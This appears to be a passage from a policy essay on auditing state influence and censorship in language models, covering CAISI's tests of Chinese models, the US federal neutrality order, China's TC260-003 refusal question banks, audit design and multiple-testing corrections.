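In December 2025, CAISI published a test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages. Its "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of a question's Party talking points that the model's answer agrees with. An answer that repeated one of four talking points would score 25%. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish and Arabic. Taken literally, this definition gives a flat refusal a score of zero, the same as an accurate answer. A model's score would therefore rise if it replaced refusals with official statements and fall if it did the reverse, although CAISI's chart labels higher scores as "more censored".

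CAISI had enlarged the question set since September and warns that the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. But it also ran two older DeepSeek models on the new questions. On those questions, Kimi's Chinese score was about the same as that of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

None of CAISI's later evaluations of Chinese models reports a political test.

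| Published | Model | Political content |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 190 questions, Chinese and English |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Enlarged set, four languages |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | None |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | None |
| July 2026, with the UK | Kimi K3 | None; cyber capabilities |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | None; cyber capabilities |

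CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on subjects such as software engineering and mathematics. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers security and safeguards. CAISI and its British counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, focusing mainly on cyber capabilities. The GLM-5.3 assessment cited in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) had the same focus.

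Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Secretary in August whether CAISI would resume political tests. Khanna points out that the government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study Chinese models for Party talking points and censorship. However, the plan calls for publishing the results only "as appropriate", so officials can decide whether to release them. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

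If officials decide whether to publish after seeing the results, the published record can mislead even when every number in it is right. CAISI partly addressed this problem when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro by committing to a set of benchmarks in advance, so that it could not pick the ones that made the model look weak. A similar commitment to publish political results, whatever they were, would make them more believable.

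European governments have also sponsored tests. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency reported that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Party's guidance of public opinion. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, quotes the Swedish study's conclusion that none of the ten companies' models was "completely free" of such guidance, with traces in languages as different as Japanese, Malay and Hindi. But American models might fail the same test. Waight and colleagues found that American models complete official Chinese phrases and describe China's government more favourably in Chinese. A trace in one model is therefore weak evidence of state influence until the auditor has checked comparable models from other countries for the same trace.

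### Neutrality rules for American models

The United States also has rules about the politics of the language models its own federal agencies buy. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for these models. A model must be "truth-seeking", which means accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, and its developer may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write both conditions into their contracts.

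Auditors from any country could agree with most of that. But the order names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and treats the incorporation of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as a fault in a model. Researchers still disagree about how much some of these concepts explain social differences. A developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to make its model dismiss or avoid these concepts, and may find it cheaper to sell the same model to everyone.

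The order is therefore state influence, in the sense that a government is using its money to change what models write, but it may or may not have caused distortion. If a model used to refuse to make accurate statements about sex differences and now makes them, the government has influenced it without distorting it. It would be a state-induced distortion if the model now left out well-supported evidence of discrimination.

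The American rules are much weaker than China's. They cover government purchases, so a company can ignore them and still sell to the public. A supplier can comply largely by disclosing documents such as its system prompts and evaluations, and the order sets no test questions or refusal rate. The pressure on companies may grow, though, because the Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy would apply to ordinary commercial services, and NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, lists an agreement for CAISI to help evaluate AI when agencies buy it.

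Researchers could look for an effect of the order by comparing models from before and after July 2025. They would ask the models about the concepts the order names and about equally contested subjects it does not mention, such as gun control. They would also need models from companies that do not sell to American agencies. If the answers from federal suppliers' models changed only on the named concepts, and those from the other companies' models did not change, the order would be a plausible cause. Owners, customers and public opinion also changed over the same period, so they would be plausible causes too.

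### China's required refusals

The Chinese counterpart is a test that companies use to show they comply with rules such as the Interim Measures. China's cybersecurity standards committee set it out in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard with the same basic design, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, each provider is to compile three banks of questions and run tests with random samples from them.

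| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The questions a model should refuse must cover 17 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism and harm to the nation's image, but also terrorism and obscenity. The other nine are forms of discrimination. The questions a model should answer must cover subjects such as China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and heroes.

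If a foreign auditor used the second bank as sensitive questions and the third as controls, every model that met the Chinese document's requirements would show a gap in refusals of at least 90 percentage points, far more than in any of Pan and Xu's comparisons. Part of that gap would reflect ordinary safety, because American models also refuse to help terrorists. But Pan and Xu would count refusals of the questions on subversion and national image as censorship, while under the Chinese document they are correct responses.

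The 5% limit on the third bank may matter even more, because it prevents a cautious company from passing by making its model refuse everything about Chinese politics. The model has to answer most questions about the political system and history, and the answers have to be acceptable. The easiest way to do both is to answer fully and follow the official account. That would help explain why some recent Chinese models rarely refuse but slant nearly every answer, although these requirements alone don't show that any particular developer trained its model for this reason.

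The document sets the size and coverage of the question banks, but the providers write the questions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company tests its model with requests for help with an armed uprising or with questions about how many people died in 1989. If companies had to publish even a sample, auditors could compare it with the topics their models will not discuss.

### What a common audit would need

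A common audit would have to include questions that embarrass several governments, not just China's. For each government, researchers could start with material it has censored, or with findings it disputes from courts and international bodies. Each question needs a control question about another country that is equally obscure and contentious. Harmless questions about the same country are less reliable controls. CEIAS cites a study that found Party slogans in DeepSeek R1's answers about culture and tourism, so researchers who used such questions as the baseline would subtract part of the state influence they were trying to measure.

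Tests should also cover subjects beyond history and human rights. According to StopFake, an Estonian report found that DeepSeek answered questions about the safety of Chinese technology with polished, official-sounding assurances. A government or company choosing a supplier may care more about those answers than about what a model says about Tiananmen.

The panel should include about as many developers from each country as possible, since adding a few Chinese services to a Western panel can make DeepSeek look ordinary. Even a balanced panel's average may not match any developer's models. Results would be more informative if they gave the tested model's distance from American, European, Chinese and other models separately, and counted each developer once, however many models it sells.

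Recording how each answer was produced is tedious but takes few resources. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is a good example of such a record. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, using the compressed version that the developer seems to serve to users. It followed the developer's recommended settings and reproduced two of the developer's published results to check its setup. Such details can change the result. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on the mathematics tests without a prompt that the developer supplied.

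However, CAISI reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, while it tested the Chinese models from their weights. This difference hardly matters for mathematics, but in a political audit, only the American answers could reflect a filter or hidden instruction on the service. An auditor should compare weights with weights and public services with public services, and record the language, the date and the country from which the questions were sent.

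The exact version matters because companies keep modifying Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warns that a company can download such a model, adapt it and rename it without disclosing where it came from. The modified model may also answer differently from the original. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it said there was. A finding about "DeepSeek" is of little use to someone running the distilled model.

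Auditors should score refusals, deflections, errors and slant separately, because a combined score depends on how they weight refusals. CAISI's alignment score measures slant, and reporting a refusal rate with it would show whether a low score comes from accurate answers or from refusals. People from several countries should check a sample of the LLM judges' decisions on every topic, since a judge may be reliable on Tiananmen but not on Xinjiang.

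Some questions should stay secret, and the auditor should replace them regularly. To keep editions of the test comparable, a few older models can answer both the old and the new questions, as two DeepSeek models did in CAISI's December test. If those models score six points higher on the new set, the new questions are probably harder on them, and the auditor should allow for that when interpreting a new model's score. The auditor can publish retired questions so that others can check whether they were fair.

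The computing would not cost much. In a hypothetical test, six governments each have 150 sensitive questions and 150 controls, and 20 models answer every question five times in each of three languages, giving 540,000 answers. At 800 tokens (pieces of words) per answer and DeepSeek V4 Pro's listed price of $3.48 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $1,500. More expensive models and long reasoning could make the cost many times higher, but writing fair questions and paying people to grade answers in several languages would probably still cost more.

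### 368 tests and 18 false alarms

A large audit will produce suspicious results even if every model treats every topic normally. Frank's screen covered 46 models and eight topics, so testing every combination separately would mean 368 tests. At the usual 5% significance level, each test has up to a one in 20 chance of raising a false alarm when the model treats the topic normally. If all the models treated all the topics normally, up to about 18 results would still look significant on average.

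The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. A result then counts only if its p-value is below 0.05/368, or about 0.00014. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also misses many real effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings to 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit:

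p_i ≤ (i / m) × 0.05

Here m is the number of tests and i is the rank of the p-value. The auditor finds the last p-value in the list that meets its limit, then accepts that result and every one above it. This invented example has ten tests, and the four not shown have p-values above 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
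| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |

The auditor would report six findings without a correction, four with Benjamini-Hochberg and two with Bonferroni. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and also under the common kinds of dependence in which related models tend to err together.

Corrections can also show that a study is too small for its claims. Frank's 32 questions include four on each of eight topics, and each topic also has four Western parallels. The most extreme result possible on a single topic, such as Tiananmen, is for a model to censor all four questions and none of the parallels. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives that result a p-value of 0.029. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, it would pass only if at least 211 of the 368 model-topic combinations were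 equally extreme. The screen can still show that a model's overall score is unusual, but it can't support separate claims about 46 models on eight topics.

More questions on each topic would solve this. For a single test, an auditor needs roughly 12 sensitive questions and 12 controls to have an 80% chance of detecting a model that censors half of the sensitive questions and 5% of the controls. With a Bonferroni correction for 368 tests, the auditor needs about 32 of each.

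Separate scores for refusal, deflection, error and slant in five languages would turn 368 tests into 7,360, with about 368 false alarms to expect. It is better to choose a few main comparisons before the audit starts and treat any other significant result as a lead. The auditor can follow up these leads by asking the same models new questions on the suspicious topics. Of the 18 or so false alarms expected from the original 368 tests, about one would look significant again.

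### Four conclusions and their evidence

Auditors often go straight from finding a difference between models to accusing a government. In a standard report, they could instead state which of four conclusions their evidence supports.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The models differ | Repeated answers to enough questions, with a correction for multiple testing | Whether the cause has anything to do with politics |
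| The difference is confined to certain topics | Matched controls on other countries, equally obscure and contentious | Whether it serves a state, a company or nobody |
| It follows one state's interests | Answers that favour that state more than other states, judged by positions listed before the test | Whether anybody steered the model |
| Somebody put it there on purpose | A filter, a hidden instruction, training documents, or versions that differ only in later training | Whether a state demanded it |

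CAISI's September test supports the claim that DeepSeek's models differ from American ones, at least in Chinese. All 190 questions were about China, so the test cannot show how DeepSeek treats other governments' narratives. Liu and colleagues' experiment goes further because it changed only the place named in each request. But it included no requests about other authoritarian states, so it cannot show that the refusals follow China's interests in particular.

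To show that a difference follows one state's interests, researchers could list the official positions of six governments before the test and score every answer against all six lists. If a model agreed with China's positions 40 points more often than the panel did, but with the other five governments' positions at most 3 points more often, that would point to China. If agreement were 40 points higher for all six, the model would be deferring to governments in general. Disputes between two states are especially useful because a model cannot defer to both.

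Even a perfect result of this kind would not prove intent, since a model can absorb official positions from its training text. The best evidence of intent usually comes from outside the answers, such as a labelling guide or a former employee's account. Comparing versions of a model can provide evidence that is nearly as good. For example, differences between DeepSeek's R1 and V3 pointed to R1's later training.

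An auditor can sometimes find signs that a company shaped its model's answers on purpose even when no state has an interest in them, as with the unusual answers that Meta's chatbot gave about Meta. Blaming a government takes evidence that officials demanded the change or that the company made it to satisfy them. A published rule requiring a 95% refusal rate is strong evidence of such a demand on services in China, but weaker evidence about a model that a Chinese company offers only abroad.

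### Objections to a common standard

Critics could object that nobody is neutral enough to run such an audit, and the government bodies that might do it make this easy to believe. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that they showed "American AI dominates". CAISI has since become NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose listed duties include ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards" (SI stands for super intelligence). Ten governments, including those of the United States and the United Kingdom, already share evaluation methods through an international network, as Just Security notes, but China is not a member.

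Some parts of an audit don't need a neutral judge. Whether an answer mentions that soldiers killed civilians in Beijing in 1989 is a yes-or-no question, and a Chinese official and an American one could agree on it even if they disagreed about whether the model should mention the killings. Judges who score slant should state their standpoint, as Ozerov does in citing a Western liberal-democratic perspective. An audit can also report the scores of judges from each country side by side. If both groups rank the models similarly, the judges' politics matter less.

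A common standard would not remove politics from the choice of facts and questions. Grading answers honestly may also be dangerous for people in China or Russia, and exiles, who can speak freely, are not typical of the people who stayed. A standard with several sponsors and published disagreements would still be fairer than one whose questions all come from a rival government.

Developers may also train their models specifically to do well on the test, and CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why this is a reasonable fear. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of which were not public, it was closer to one released eight months earlier. DeepSeek may have trained on material like the public tests, or may have reported only the tests on which it did well. Political questions are easier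 to prepare for than these benchmarks, because a developer can write a few hundred acceptable answers and leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

Secret questions are a good defence against developers training their models to pass the test, but only when the auditor can run the model privately. A company that hosts its own model can record every question it receives, so the auditor should use each secret question once on such a model and then publish it. A model that does much better on published questions than on new ones has probably been trained to pass the test. Including real users' questions also makes an audit harder for models to recognise. An audit succeeds if a developer responds by making its model accurate on every political subject that an auditor might raise.

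Finally, results go out of date quickly. R1 was eight months old when CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, and later models have since replaced all three that it tested. Much of that delay was avoidable. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and CAISI's cyber assessment followed on September 17. According to Just Security, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 took only days. An automated political test could run as soon as a model is released, and people could then check a sample of the results.

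Old results also have some value when compared across versions. If five successive versions of a model follow the same government's positions, a buyer has reason to expect the sixth to do so too. If the slant appears suddenly in one version, researchers can use that version's date to work out which laws, owners and training methods to examine. A buyer should still test the version they plan to install, in the language and with the settings that its users will have.
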